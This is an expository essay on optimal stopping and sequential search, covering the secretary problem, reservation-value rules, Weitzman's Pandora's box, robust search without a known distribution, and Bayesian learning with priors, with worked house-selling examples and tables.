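# Optimal search without knowing the payoff distribution: the secretary problem and its robust variants

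## The search problem and what counts as success

In sequential search, a searcher chooses one of several options that appear one at a time, and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. The problem belongs to optimal stopping theory, the part of probability theory that deals with when to act on observations that keep arriving. *Knowing When to Stop* (Hill, 2009) traces the subject to 1875, when the English mathematician Arthur Cayley worked out when a buyer of lottery tickets should stop. Economists now study sequential search as job search or price search, and mathematicians study a closely related problem known as the secretary problem.

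The standard example is selling a house. A buyer makes an offer, and the owner can either accept it, which ends the search, or refuse it and wait for the next buyer, who may offer more or less. While she waits, she keeps paying for the house. *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a textbook by the statistician Thomas Ferguson, describes her difficulty as knowing that a better offer will eventually come, but not whether it will be better by enough to cover the cost of waiting.

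An owner who knows how likely offers of each size are can work out a cutoff and take the first offer that reaches it. Most owners don't know these probabilities. What they can be sure of achieving then depends on which of several reasonable definitions of success they use.

### What varies from one model to another

Some searchers can put a value on each option, while others can only rank the options they have seen. The worked notes *House Selling and Buying, Snell's Envelope* describe a person who faces both situations. When he sells his house, he receives offers in money. When he buys the next one, he cares about several things besides the price, so he can only rank the houses from best to worst, and the policy he used for selling no longer applies. After each viewing, the buyer knows the house's relative rank, meaning its place among the houses seen so far. A house better than all earlier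 ones is a record, but a later house may be better still.

The information a searcher sees is distinct from what determines her payoff. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, reserves the name "secretary problem" for cases where the payoff depends on the observations only through their relative ranks. This includes a game in which the player turns over numbered slips of paper and wins only by stopping at the largest number, even though she sees every value.

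Recall is the right to go back and take an option passed over. A house seller often has some recall, since last week's buyer may still be interested. Ikuta (1988) points out that modellers had usually assumed a refused offer was either gone for ever or available for ever, although in practice the searcher often can't be sure whether it is still available.

In the basic secretary problem, the number of options is fixed and the searcher knows it, so she can recognise the last option when it arrives. The textbook house-selling problem has no last buyer, so only the cost of waiting gives the seller a reason to stop.

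That cost comes in two forms. With a fixed cost *c* per offer, an owner who stops at the *n*th offer, *X*ₙ, ends up with *X*ₙ − *nc*, or with max(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) − *nc* if she has recall. The other form is a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies every payoff once for each further round of search. A payoff *y* collected after *t* rounds is then worth δᵗ*y* at the start. The two behave differently when the stakes change. A fee of €2,000 per offer weighs heavily on someone selling a boat and hardly at all on someone selling an estate, while a discount factor takes the same share from both. (Guarantees that take the form of a fraction therefore sit more comfortably with discounting.)

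Finally, the searcher may have an outside option, which she already holds and can take without searching, such as a standing bid from a property dealer. *Robust Sequential Search* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2020) combines an outside option with discounting, full recall and an unlimited supply of options, so its setting is very different from the secretary problem.

Real searches seldom fit one model. Ferguson's example is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who lost his first wife in 1611 and then spent nearly two years considering eleven candidates to be his second. Kepler was strongly drawn to the fifth, but friends persuaded him to propose to the fourth, who turned him down. He eventually married the fifth. Kepler had believed he had recall, meaning that he could return to earlier candidates, but the refusal showed that his recall was limited. He continued after being refused, and Ferguson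 takes this as a sign that he wasn't holding out for only the very best.

### Rules, averages and guarantees

A value distribution gives the probability that an option's value falls in any given range. Most of the models assume that values are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. In a house sale, this assumption rules out a market that cools over the summer and buyers who bid low because they have heard that others did.

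A stopping rule specifies, for every history of options the searcher might have seen, the probability that she stops at that point. It can depend only on what she has seen so far. The probability is usually 0 or 1. If it is in between, the rule is randomized, and the searcher in effect tosses a weighted coin. The rule's expected payoff is the probability-weighted average of what she ends up with, after waiting costs, over all the sequences the value distribution can produce.

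The expected payoff therefore depends on both the rule and the distribution. An owner who accepts the first offer of €300,000 or more may do well if buyers offer anything up to €400,000, but she will never sell if no buyer goes above €250,000. A rule's worst-case guarantee is what it achieves under the least favourable distribution that the searcher considers possible. Hill describes one way to find such guarantees by imagining an opponent, often called Nature, who may assign the values and probabilities however she likes. The guarantee can be a sum of money, a probability, or a fraction of some benchmark, and a rule with a good guarantee of one kind may have a useless one of another.

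### Three states of knowledge

The searcher may know the value distribution. *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution* calls this case "full information", although the owner still doesn't know what the next buyer will offer. She can use the distribution to compute the expected payoff of any rule, so the best rule is the one with the highest expected payoff. If offers are i.i.d., she has nothing to learn from past ones.

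She may instead not know the distribution but have a prior, meaning probabilities over the possible distributions. Suppose she thinks the market is equally likely to be strong, with offers spread evenly between €200,000 and €400,000, or weak, with offers spread evenly between €100,000 and €300,000. An offer of €120,000 is then both something to accept or refuse and proof that the market is weak. An offer of €250,000 is equally likely in both markets, so it doesn't change her beliefs. Offers that are independent given the distribution are not independent given only what she knows, because each is potential evidence about the rest. *Optimal Strategies for Selling an Asset* studies this situation, including when the selling policies for a known distribution keep their properties in it. She still has a best rule, the one with the highest expected payoff averaged over the prior, though Schlag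 and Zapechelnyuk call the problem of finding it "usually intractable".

The searcher may also have neither the distribution nor a prior. Treating every distribution as equally likely would itself be a prior, with its own best rule. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk ask how a shopper could form a prior about prices in stores she has never visited, and how she would defend the resulting rule to friends with different priors. Without a prior, the searcher has no single average to maximize, so she has to compare rules distribution by distribution or by their worst cases.

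A searcher who doesn't know the payoff distribution may still know something about the options. In the secretary problem, she knows that they arrive in random order, and in Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's model, she knows that they are i.i.d. draws. Without any such assumption, the good options could appear wherever she is least likely to stop. Hill's "partial information" includes an intermediate case, in which the searcher knows only the mean and standard deviation of each value.

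### Four targets

The most demanding goal is to choose the best option in the whole sequence. Any other choice counts as a failure, whether it is the second best or the worst. A rule's score is its probability of success. The well-known 37% rule was designed for this goal. The searcher passes over roughly the first 37% of the options, then takes the next one that is better than all those before it.

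Someone content with the second or third best can aim for a high rank. Success is then measured by the expected rank of the option chosen, or by the probability of choosing one of the best *k*. Hill compares this searcher to an Olympic athlete who wants a medal, not necessarily gold.

Ranks don't show how far apart the options are in value. A searcher who cares about these differences can aim for a high value relative to the hindsight maximum, the best value in the whole sequence. A rule's score is then the expected value of the option it picks divided by the expected hindsight maximum. The rule's competitive ratio is its lowest score over all allowed distributions.

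But nobody can see the offers still to come, and one may reasonably object to measuring a searcher against someone who can. The remaining target uses a more modest benchmark: the expected payoff of the best rule for the true distribution, in the hands of a searcher who knows the odds and not the future. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk compute the fraction of this benchmark that a rule earns, at the outset and again after every possible history. The worst case over distributions and histories is the rule's performance ratio, and a rule with the highest possible performance ratio is what they call robust. (Usage is not uniform. They list "competitive ratio" among the keywords of their own paper, although their benchmark is not the hindsight maximum.)

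A single run of five offers can show how these targets differ. Suppose that exactly five buyers will come, that waiting costs nothing, that a refused offer is gone, and that each offer is equally likely to be anything between zero and €400,000. The offers are €60,000, €114,000, €120,000, €118,000 and €116,000. Runs this low are rare, since only about one in 400 has no offer above €120,000.

The comparison with the best rule works backwards from the last buyer. With one buyer left, the owner can expect €200,000, the average offer. With two left, she should take the next offer if it beats €200,000. Half the time it does, and it then averages €300,000. The other half of the time she waits for the last buyer and can expect €200,000, so her overall expectation is €250,000. Repeating the step gives about €278,000 with three buyers left and €297,000 with four. All five offers fall short of these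 sums, so the last column of the table is the offer divided by what the owner could have expected from refusing it, except for the final offer, after which there is nothing to wait for.

| Offer taken | Rank among the five | Share of the hindsight maximum | Share of the best rule's expected payoff at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st: €60,000 | 5th | 50% | 20% |
| 2nd: €114,000 | 4th | 95% | 41% |
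| 3rd: €120,000 | 1st | 100% | 48% |
| 4th: €118,000 | 2nd | 98% | 59% |
| 5th: €116,000 | 3rd | 97% | 100% |

An owner who takes the third of the five offers gets the best option, the top rank and 100% of the hindsight maximum. But the €120,000 she accepts is less than half of the best rule's expected payoff at that point, which was €250,000. An owner who takes the second offer gets only the fourth-best of the five, but still receives 95% of the hindsight maximum because the top four offers are close together.

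In the last row, an owner who knows the distribution and follows the best rule is right to refuse the first four offers, but she gets only €116,000, less than the owner who was lucky and stopped at €120,000. One run can't separate luck from judgement, so the scores defined above are assigned to rules and averaged over all the runs a distribution can produce.

### Does a lower target help?

In the conclusion of their 2021 paper in *Theoretical Economics*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk argue that searching without a known distribution is difficult because of the desire for the "very highest" payoff. Search becomes easier, they write, "if one reduces the target" and is satisfied with a payoff that is "relatively high".

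By "very highest" they mean the highest expected payoff given the searcher's beliefs, not the single best option in the sequence. Their remark is about moving from the best rule for a particular prior to a rule that achieves a good fraction of the optimum under every distribution, so it doesn't directly cover ranks or the hindsight maximum. By "easier" they mean that they could solve a very general version of the problem with a simple rule and few assumptions, which doesn't rule out a poor guarantee.

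The guarantees also measure different things. A one-half chance of getting the very best option and an assured half of the hindsight maximum are both "one half", but a searcher might have good reason to prefer either. The remark still suggests a question that applies to all of these targets. If a searcher who doesn't know the value distribution aims for something relatively high instead of the very best, which ways of lowering the target improve what she can guarantee, by how much, and why?

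## Search when the distribution is known

Economists took up search with a known distribution in the 1960s, starting with a version in which the searcher makes only one decision.

### Choosing the number of quotes in advance

Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, began with the fact that sellers of the same thing charge different prices. In February 1959, 27 Chicago dealers quoted prices between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. A buyer can't tell which dealer is cheapest without asking, and asking takes time. In Stigler's model, she decides beforehand how many sellers to ask, then buys from the cheapest of them.

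His simplest example has half the sellers charging $2 and half charging $3. With one quote, the buyer expects to pay $2.50. The cheapest of two quotes averages $2.25, the cheapest of three $2.125, and the cheapest of four about $2.06. Each extra quote saves half as much as the one before, so she should add quotes until the next would save less than it costs. At 10 cents a quote she should get three, for a total of about $2.43 including the cost of the quotes.

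If the first seller asks $2, this plan wastes 20 cents on two more quotes, since no other seller can beat that price. If all three ask $3, the buyer stops even though another quote would be well worth its price. A buyer who decides after each quote whether to get another continues until she hears $2. That takes two quotes on average, so her average total falls to $2.20.

### The reservation value

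McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, analysed an unemployed worker who knows the distribution of wages for her skills. She pays a fixed cost *k* for each offer and decides whether to accept it before seeing the next, with no limit on the number of offers. The value of the next offer is *X*, and *c* is the expected value of refusing the current offer and continuing to search optimally, net of future search costs.

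Because offers are i.i.d. and never run out, a worker who refuses one is in the same position whatever she has seen, so *c* is the same at every stage. She should accept an offer *x* if it is at least *c* and refuse it otherwise, which makes *c* her cutoff, or reservation value.

To find it, look one step ahead. If she continues, she pays *k* and sees *X*. She then either takes *X* or searches on, which is worth *c*, and she picks the larger:

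*c* = E[max(*c*, *X*)] − *k*

where E stands for the expected value. The larger of *c* and *X* equals *c* plus whatever *X* adds above it. Write (*X* − *c*)⁺ for that excess, which is zero when *X* falls short of *c*. Then *c* cancels from both sides and leaves

*k* = E[(*X* − *c*)⁺].

The left side is the cost of seeing one more offer, and the right side is the expected improvement over *c* from seeing it. The expected improvement shrinks as *c* rises, so only one value of *c* satisfies the equation for a given *k*.

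With a discount factor δ instead of a fixed cost, the searcher pays nothing to continue, but whatever she gets comes a round later:

*c* = δ E[max(*c*, *X*)].

Raising *c* by 1 raises the right-hand side by at most δ, which is less than 1, so this equation also has only one solution. The same substitution turns it into (1 − δ)*c* = δ E[(*X* − *c*)⁺]. The left side is now what she loses by receiving *c* one round late. In *Search*, McMillan and Rothschild (1994) include both the discount factor δ and the search cost *k*, which gives *c* = δ E[max(*c*, *X*)] − *k*.

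The one-step equations depend on the searcher's position never changing. Kohn and Shavell (1974), in *The Theory of Search*, found a more general reason to expect a cutoff. Suppose a searcher would stop with an option worth *y* in hand, and replace that option with one worth *y* + 1. Stopping is now worth 1 more, but the value of continuing rises by less than 1, because she would collect the extra 1 later, or not at all if she took something better. So she still stops. The argument also covers searchers who are learning about the distribution as they search, although their cutoff can move after every observation.

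A searcher whose outside option is worth more than *c* should take it and never begin searching. McCall used this comparison to separate "discouraged workers", whose income without a job exceeds what search would bring them, from people who are unemployed because they are waiting for a good enough offer.

### An example with uniform values

Let values be uniform on [0, 1], meaning spread evenly between 0 and 1. One can read 1 as the €400,000 that was the highest possible offer for the house. An offer beats a cutoff *c* with probability 1 − *c*, and then beats it by (1 − *c*)/2 on average, so E[(*X* − *c*)⁺] = (1 − *c*)²/2. Setting this equal to *k* gives

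*c* = 1 − √(2*k*).

For discounting, E[max(*c*, *X*)] = (1 + *c*²)/2, and solving the resulting quadratic gives

*c* = (1 − √(1 − δ²))/δ.

| Cost of waiting | Cutoff | Chance that an offer is good enough | Average number of offers seen | Average value accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost 0.08 | 0.600 | 40% | 2.5 | 0.800 |
| Fixed cost 0.02 | 0.800 | 20% | 5.0 | 0.900 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 0.627 | 37% | 2.7 | 0.813 |
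| Discount factor 0.99 | 0.868 | 13% | 7.6 | 0.934 |

The average number of offers is one divided by the chance of accepting each one, as in McCall's formula for the expected length of unemployment. This makes the second row easy to check. The accepted offer averages 0.9, and subtracting the search cost for an average of five offers at 0.02 each leaves 0.8, which equals the cutoff.

A searcher following Stigler's plan at the same cost of 0.02 per offer would collect six offers. The best of *n* uniform values averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so her expected payoff after search costs would be 0.857 − 0.12 = 0.737. Deciding after each offer whether to continue raises that payoff to 0.8 and takes one fewer offer on average.

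### Why recall is worth nothing here

The right to go back to a refused offer is worth nothing when the distribution is known, offers are i.i.d., the waiting cost is constant and there is no last offer. The searcher refused the offer because it was below her cutoff, *c*. Her cutoff stays the same, so she would refuse the offer again.

Suppose the searcher has full recall and her best option so far is worth *y*, which is less than *c*. If she continues under discounting, she will hold the larger of *y* and *X* next round, and she can still search on, which is worth *c*. So continuing is worth δ E[max(*y*, *X*, *c*)]. Because *y* is less than *c*, it drops out, leaving δ E[max(*X*, *c*)], which equals *c*. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk therefore write the optimal payoff with best-so-far option *y* as max{*y*, *c*}.

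McMillan and Rothschild point out that this fails when the searcher's situation changes during the search. If each offer costs more to obtain than the last, her cutoff falls, and an offer she once refused may become acceptable. Having a fixed number of options or learning about the distribution has a similar effect.

This gives economists a way to test the model, since people who know the distribution and face a constant search cost should never go back to an earlier offer. In *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest compared the model with the browsing and buying records of online shoppers. They rejected sequential search with a known price distribution, partly because of the patterns of recall and partly because the decision to keep searching didn't depend on the prices already seen. Stigler's model, in which shoppers collect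 a fixed number of quotes, described their behavior better, even though that plan is worse in theory.

### More spread raises the cutoff

A risk-averse searcher who has to take the first offer prefers offers that vary little, but one who can refuse offers benefits from variation, because she can turn down the low ones and accept a high one. All the distributions in the table below have the same mean, 0.5.

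| Distribution of values | Cutoff with fixed cost 0.02 | Cutoff with discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.480 | 0.450 |
| Uniform on [0.4, 0.6] | 0.511 | 0.457 |
| Uniform on [0.25, 0.75] | 0.609 | 0.512 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.800 | 0.627 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.960 | 0.818 |

The cutoff is also the expected payoff from searching, so the searcher with a fixed cost expects twice as much in the last row as in the first, even though the offers are no better on average.

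These figures assume the searcher wants to maximize the average payoff, whether in money or something else. For a risk-averse searcher, a wider spread of money values with the same mean can raise or lower the cutoff, because it also lowers the average utility of an offer. Kohn and Shavell show that if the spread leaves average utility unchanged, the cutoff always rises, so even a risk-averse person prefers to search where offers vary more.

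### Options with different distributions and costs

So far every option has come from the same distribution, and the only choice has been when to stop. Often a searcher also chooses where to look next. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a searcher, Pandora, who faces several closed boxes. Each box has its own opening cost, delay and independent value distribution. She can open them in any order, has full recall, and keeps only the best thing she finds.

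In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but would use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period. The company should develop omega first, because that gives an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. This is true even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, has a higher average saving, and is worth 55.5 on its own, against 19.7 for omega.

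Pandora uses the equation above to calculate a reservation value for each box, as if she had an endless supply of boxes of that kind. She opens the box with the highest reservation value first, and stops when her best find is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed. The equation gives 55.8 for alpha and 58.0 for omega. The reason to open a box now rather than later is that its contents might end the search. Finding 240 in omega would certainly end it, but if alpha turned out to be worth 55, the company would still develop omega.

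Each box's number depends only on that box, but Weitzman acknowledges that this result breaks down easily. For example, if the company could develop only one technology, it should pick alpha. If the boxes' contents are not independent, no simple ranking is known to work in general. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets the searcher take a box without opening it, and finds that both the search order and the stopping rule can change.

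### When the number of options is fixed

In the next case, the options are again i.i.d., but exactly *n* remain, waiting is free, and the searcher cannot return to an option she has refused. Each refusal now changes her position because it leaves her with one fewer chance. Backward induction gives her cutoffs, as it gave the earlier figures for the five house buyers.

Let *v*(*n*) be what she can expect with *n* options still to come. With none left she gets nothing, so *v*(0) = 0. With *n* + 1 left, she sees the next one and takes the larger of its value and *v*(*n*), which is what she would get by refusing it. So *v*(*n* + 1) = E[max(*v*(*n*), *X*)], and for uniform values on [0, 1] this is

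*v*(*n* + 1) = (1 + *v*(*n*)²)/2.

Multiplying the first four values by €400,000 gives the house seller's sums. Including a fixed cost *k* means subtracting it at each step. The table gives the expected payoff from *n* further offers, with and without this cost.

| Offers still to come | Free waiting, no recall | Fixed cost 0.02, no recall | Fixed cost 0.02, full recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
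| 2 | 0.625 | 0.595 | 0.629 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.657 | 0.698 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.722 | 0.756 |
| 10 | 0.861 | 0.778 | 0.792 |
| 20 | 0.920 | 0.798 | 0.800 |

In the two columns without recall, each figure is also the cutoff for the current offer. A searcher with free waiting and 20 offers still to come should accept nothing below 0.92. With two to come, her cutoff falls to 0.625, and she has to take the last offer whatever it is. An offer of 0.7 is far too low at the start but good enough near the end, so by then she would like to be able to return to offers she рejected earlier.

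With recall, the cutoff stays at 0.8. Under Weitzman's rule for identical boxes, she keeps searching until an offer reaches that cutoff or the offers run out, in which case she returns to the best one. Recall is worth about 0.034 with five offers to come but less than 0.002 with twenty, and its value approaches zero as the number of offers grows.

If waiting is free and she has recall, she should look at everything and take the hindsight maximum, which for ten uniform values averages 0.909. Without recall she expects 0.861, or 95% of that. (The share depends on the distribution, but for i.i.d. values it is never below about 0.745.)

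### What the searcher has to know

To compute a cutoff for an endless search, the searcher needs to know the cost of waiting and only the part of the distribution above the cutoff. Weitzman notes that rearranging the probabilities below the cutoff leaves it unchanged. In the uniform example with a fixed cost of 0.02, the cutoff would still be 0.8 if every offer below 0.8 were worth zero.

This helps only a little, because she still needs to know the upper end of the distribution, and in this example only one offer in five comes from there. After four offers, there is a 41% chance that she has seen none from the upper end.

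Suppose she believes values are uniform on [0, 1] and uses the cutoff 0.8, but they are actually uniform on some other range. The cost is still 0.02 per offer.

| True range of values | Chance that she accepts an offer | Average number of offers seen | Her expected payoff | Payoff of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.75 | 0 | no end | unlimited loss | 0.577 |
| 0 to 0.81 | 1.2% | 81 | −0.815 | 0.630 |
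| 0 to 0.9 | 11% | 9 | 0.670 | 0.710 |
| 0 to 1 | 20% | 5 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0 to 2 | 60% | 1.7 | 1.367 | 1.717 |
| 0 to 10 | 92% | 1.1 | 5.378 | 9.368 |

If no offer is ever worth more than 0.75, she refuses every offer and keeps paying to search. After 50 offers she has spent 1.00, more than any of them was worth. Being able to go back to earlier offers doesn't help, because she never decides to stop. The same failure can occur if she discounts future payoffs instead of paying for each offer. With a discount factor of 0.9 her cutoff is 0.627, so if the true range is 0 to 0.6, she gets nothing, when she could have expected 0.376 had she known the range.

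If offers are better than she thinks, she stops too early. Within this family of distributions, she never loses more than about half of what she could have had, but that limit depends on the distributions being uniform. Suppose that 999 offers in 1,000 are worth 0.8 and the remaining one is worth 1,000. The best cutoff is 980, and its expected payoff is also 980. With a cutoff of 0.8, she takes the first offer, and her expected payoff is about 1.8.

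Smaller errors do less damage. When the true range is 0 to 0.9, she loses only 6% of the best payoff. The rule is dangerous because overestimating by another tenth turns a modest loss into a ruinous one, and because it includes no step for reconsidering, even after forty refusals.

Economists recognised the problem early. Stigler conceded that a buyer entering a wholly new market would have no idea how much to search. In *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, Rothschild (1974) called it "a very poor assumption" that shoppers know the distribution, given how little economists knew about prices and how much the pattern varied from one market to another. He cited a 1971 draft of *On probabilistic models of consumer search for information* (Gastwirth, 1976), now the usual reference, as having shown that the cutoff rule's optimality is not robust to errors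 in the assumed distribution.

McCall described the same mistakes in the labour market. Workers who overrate their prospects stay unemployed too long, and those who underrate them accept too soon or give up looking. Krueger and Mueller (2016) found some evidence of the first mistake when they followed unemployed workers in New Jersey and compared the lowest wages the workers would accept with the predictions of a job-search model. On average, these wages started too high and fell too slowly. Krueger and Mueller attributed this to workers misjudging their prospects or basing their demands on their previous wage. McCall suggested that the worker should revise her estimate of the distribution, and therefore her cutoff, after each offer.

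## Learning the distribution during the search

McCall suggested that a searcher revise her estimate of the distribution after each offer. In Bayesian decision theory, she starts with a prior, which gives each candidate distribution a probability. After each offer, she multiplies each probability by how likely the offer was under that distribution, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. She accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much as she can now expect from continuing.

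Take the case with a fixed cost *k* per offer and no recall, and let *V*(*h*) be the expected payoff from continuing after a history *h* of offers. Then

*V*(*h*) = E[max(*X*, *V*(*h*, *X*)) | *h*] − *k*,

where (*h*, *X*) is the same history with the next offer added. This looks like the equation for the reservation value, except that *V* can change with every offer. She accepts an offer *x* if *x* ≥ *V*(*h*, *x*), so *x* appears on both sides. A higher offer is worth more if she takes it, but it may also make her more hopeful about what she would get by refusing it.

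### Accepting a worse offer and refusing a better one

Consider again the house seller who thinks her market is equally likely to be strong (offers from €200,000 to €400,000) or weak (€100,000 to €300,000). Suppose each further offer costs her €36,000, a steep figure that makes the effect easy to see. Her cutoff would be €180,000 if she knew the market was weak and €280,000 if she knew it was strong.

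Only an offer below €200,000 or above €300,000 settles which market she is in. To find the value *V* of continuing at even odds, in thousands of euros, look at the next offer:

- With probability 1/4 it is below 200. She then has the larger of the offer and 180, which averages 182.
- With probability 1/4 it is above 300. She accepts it, and it averages 350.
- With probability 1/2 it is some amount *Y* between 200 and 300. Her beliefs stay the same, so she has the larger of *Y* and *V*.

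So *V* = 182/4 + 350/4 + E[max(*Y*, *V*)]/2 − 36, which gives *V* ≈ 223.

| First offer | What she concludes | Value of continuing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 to €180,000 | Market is weak | €180,000 | Refuse |
| €180,000 to €200,000 | Market is weak | €180,000 | Accept |
| €200,000 to €223,000 | Still even odds | €223,000 | Refuse |
| €223,000 to €300,000 | Still even odds | €223,000 | Accept |
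| Above €300,000 | Market is strong | €280,000 | Accept |

She should accept €190,000 but refuse €210,000. The higher offer is €20,000 better, but it also raises the value of continuing to search by €43,000, because it doesn't rule out a strong market.

Recall now has some value too, unlike in an endless search with a known distribution. If she could return to earlier offers, she would refuse anything from €200,000 up to about €241,000, rather than only up to €223,000. She might refuse €230,000, receive an offer of €150,000, conclude that the market was weak, and go back to the €230,000.

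Rothschild's own, starker example is described by Harstad and Postlewaite (1979) in *Expected Utility-Maximizing Price Search with Learning*. A shopper pays 0.01 per quote and thinks that either every store charges 3, or 99% of stores charge 1 and the rest charge 2. She stops searching if she is quoted 3, since no store is cheaper, but tries another store if she is quoted 2, since the next one will almost certainly charge 1.

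The effect can occur even when no offer reveals the distribution with certainty. In *Optimal Search, Learning and Implementation*, Gershkov and Moldovanu (2011) study a problem equivalent to that of a seller with two buyers and no waiting cost. She gives probability 0.2 to values being uniform on [0, 1] and 0.8 to a distribution concentrated near 1, under which the chance of a value below *x* is *x*¹². She should accept a first offer between 0.513 and 0.691, refuse one between 0.691 and 0.895, and accept anything higher. A low offer makes her nearly certain that values are uniform, but as offers rise through the middle range, her forecast of the second offer rises faster than the offers do. A buyer who understood this would have a reason to understate the house's value to him.

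### Rothschild's model

Rothschild studied the general problem of a shopper who knows which prices are possible but not how common each is. She pays a fixed cost for each quote and cannot return to an earlier one. After any history of quotes, the prices at which she would buy form her "acceptance set". This set may have gaps, meaning that she would reject one price but accept a higher one.

The set of prices a shopper will accept generally grows as the search goes on, because seeing only high prices discourages her. Rothschild showed that after some finite number of quotes she will accept any price, whatever she has seen, provided her prior allows for the distribution being worse than she expects. (Someone certain of the distribution never gets discouraged.) She therefore cannot keep paying for quotes forever, as a searcher with a mistaken fixed cutoff could. Because the number of quotes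 is limited, a computer can in principle find the best rule by working backwards. As when the distribution is known, cheaper quotes make the shopper choosier, whatever her prior.

Gaps in the acceptance set matter to economists because they mean that demand can rise with price. If shoppers buy at 3 but walk away at 2, a store can sell more by raising its price from 2 to 3. Janssen, Parakhonyak and Parakhonyak (2014) write in *Non-Reservation Price Equilibria and Consumer Search* that most later models of consumer search avoided this problem by assuming that shoppers know the price distribution. They modelled two sellers with the same production cost, which shoppers don't know, as when drivers buy petrol without knowing the wholesale price. For some parameter values, shoppers on their first visit reject some prices but accept higher ones.

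Janssen and colleagues point out that the online shopping records studied by De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest conflict with shoppers using a cutoff, but not with shoppers deciding after each quote whether to continue.

### Why a Dirichlet prior restores the cutoff

Rothschild proved that the cutoff returns if the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for the unknown probabilities of a fixed list of outcomes. A searcher with this prior behaves as though she had already seen some imaginary offers before starting. Let *aᵢ* be the number of imaginary offers of value *vᵢ* (it needn't be a whole number), and let *A* be their total. After *n* real offers, of which *nᵢ* had value *vᵢ*, her probability that the next offer will have that value is

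(*aᵢ* + *nᵢ*)/(*A* + *n*).

Suppose the possible offers are €100,000, €200,000, €300,000 and €400,000, and she starts with one imaginary offer of each. Each value has a probability of 25%, and the expected next offer is €250,000. If the first real offer is €200,000, the counts become 1, 2, 1 and 1, the probabilities become 20%, 40%, 20% and 20%, and the expected next offer falls to €240,000. If the first real offer were €300,000 instead, the expected next offer would rise to €260,000.

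The better offer is worth €100,000 more to her if she stops, but it raises her forecast of the next offer by only €20,000. In general, replacing an offer *x* with a higher offer *y* moves one of the *A* + *n* counts from *x* to *y*, so her forecast rises by (*y* − *x*)/(*A* + *n*), which is always less than *y* − *x*. Rothschild proves that, in a search of any length, the value of continuing never rises by more than the offer does. So if she would accept *x*, she would also accept *y*.

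This works because of a property that Harstad and Postlewaite call neutrality, which means that seeing one value leaves the relative odds of all the others unchanged. If a seller with a Dirichlet prior receives an offer of €200,000, the odds of €300,000 relative to €400,000 stay the same. The cutoff failed in the two-market example because one offer changed the odds of many others at once. Neutrality is convenient but not very believable for house prices, where an offer of €300,000 is surely evidence about the chance of €310,000. Rothschild himself called the Dirichlet "quite a special case".

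Even with a Dirichlet prior, the best rule may not be a cutoff price if the searcher cares about utility and decides how much to buy. Harstad and Postlewaite give an example in which a shopper buys at a price of 3 but keeps looking after a quote of 1/4. The lower price would let her buy 8 units instead of 2/3 of a unit, but the extra units add little, so her utility from buying rises only from 40.7 to 48, while the expected utility of looking again rises from 40.4 to 49.2. They also show that a cutoff is still optimal for homogeneous utility functions, a broad class in which multiplying all consumption by some factor multiplies utility by a fixed power of that factor.

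### Other conditions for a cutoff

According to Gershkov and Moldovanu, Rosenfield and Shapiro (1981) gave the first general conditions for a cutoff in Rothschild's problem. Suppose a seller has seen *m* offers. The first condition is that if one of them had been higher, later offers would look at least as good to her as they do now. The second limits how much better they can look. If the past offer had been higher by a small amount ε, the expected excess of the next offer over any level *x*, E[(*X* − *x*)⁺], can rise by no more than it would if every future offer went up by ε/*m*.

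Seierstad (1992), in *Reservation Prices in Optimal Stopping*, replaced the second condition with one on all past offers together. Raising every past offer by ε must not increase the chance that the next offer exceeds any given level by more than adding ε to the next offer itself would.

Normally distributed values with an unknown mean and a known spread meet these conditions if the prior for the mean is also normal. After *m* offers, the seller's forecast is a weighted average of her prior mean and the offers, with the prior counting as τ offers. Raising one past offer by ε raises the forecast by ε/(τ + *m*), which is less than ε/*m*.

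With full recall, an even simpler rule is sometimes optimal. The searcher looks only one offer ahead and stops as soon as the expected improvement on her best offer so far, E[(*X* − *y*)⁺], is no more than *k*, where *y* is that best offer. This is optimal if the expected improvement can never rise again once it has fallen that low. That condition holds when the distribution is known, because *y* never falls, but it can fail when she is still learning the distribution. Lehrer and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, separate the change in the expected improvement into a fallback effect, which is never positive because *y* can only rise, and a learning effect, which can go either way. The expected improvement can't rise under a Dirichlet prior, but it can when offers are normal with an unknown mean, even though that case gives a cutoff without recall. If the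 spread is unknown as well, as in Baucells and Zorc (2025), a single cutoff generally fails even with recall.

Lehrer and Li found that the one-step rule is often optimal if the searcher learns less about each offer. In their main model there are two candidate distributions, and she learns an offer's exact value only if it beats her best so far. Otherwise she learns only that it didn't, much as with an employer's rejection letter. If she could see every value, an offer just short of her best could make the distribution look better without improving her best offer, which would make further search more attractive. When she can't tell near misses from much worse offers, every failure to improve makes her more pessimistic. The restriction gives her a simpler rule but not a higher payoff, since a searcher who saw every value could ignore the extra detail.

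*Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) extends cutoffs to problems like Pandora's, where the searcher also chooses which source to try next. Each source has a reservation price that she revises as she learns about it. Choosing by these prices is optimal if they can only fall during the search, which rules out cases where good news raises them.

### Objections to relying on a prior

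All of these results take the prior as given and don't answer Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's question of where a shopper would get one. A Bayesian can answer that few searches begin in complete ignorance. The shopper has bought similar things and seen other shops, and a vague prior can express how little she knows. If her prior is wrong, the evidence will eventually correct it.

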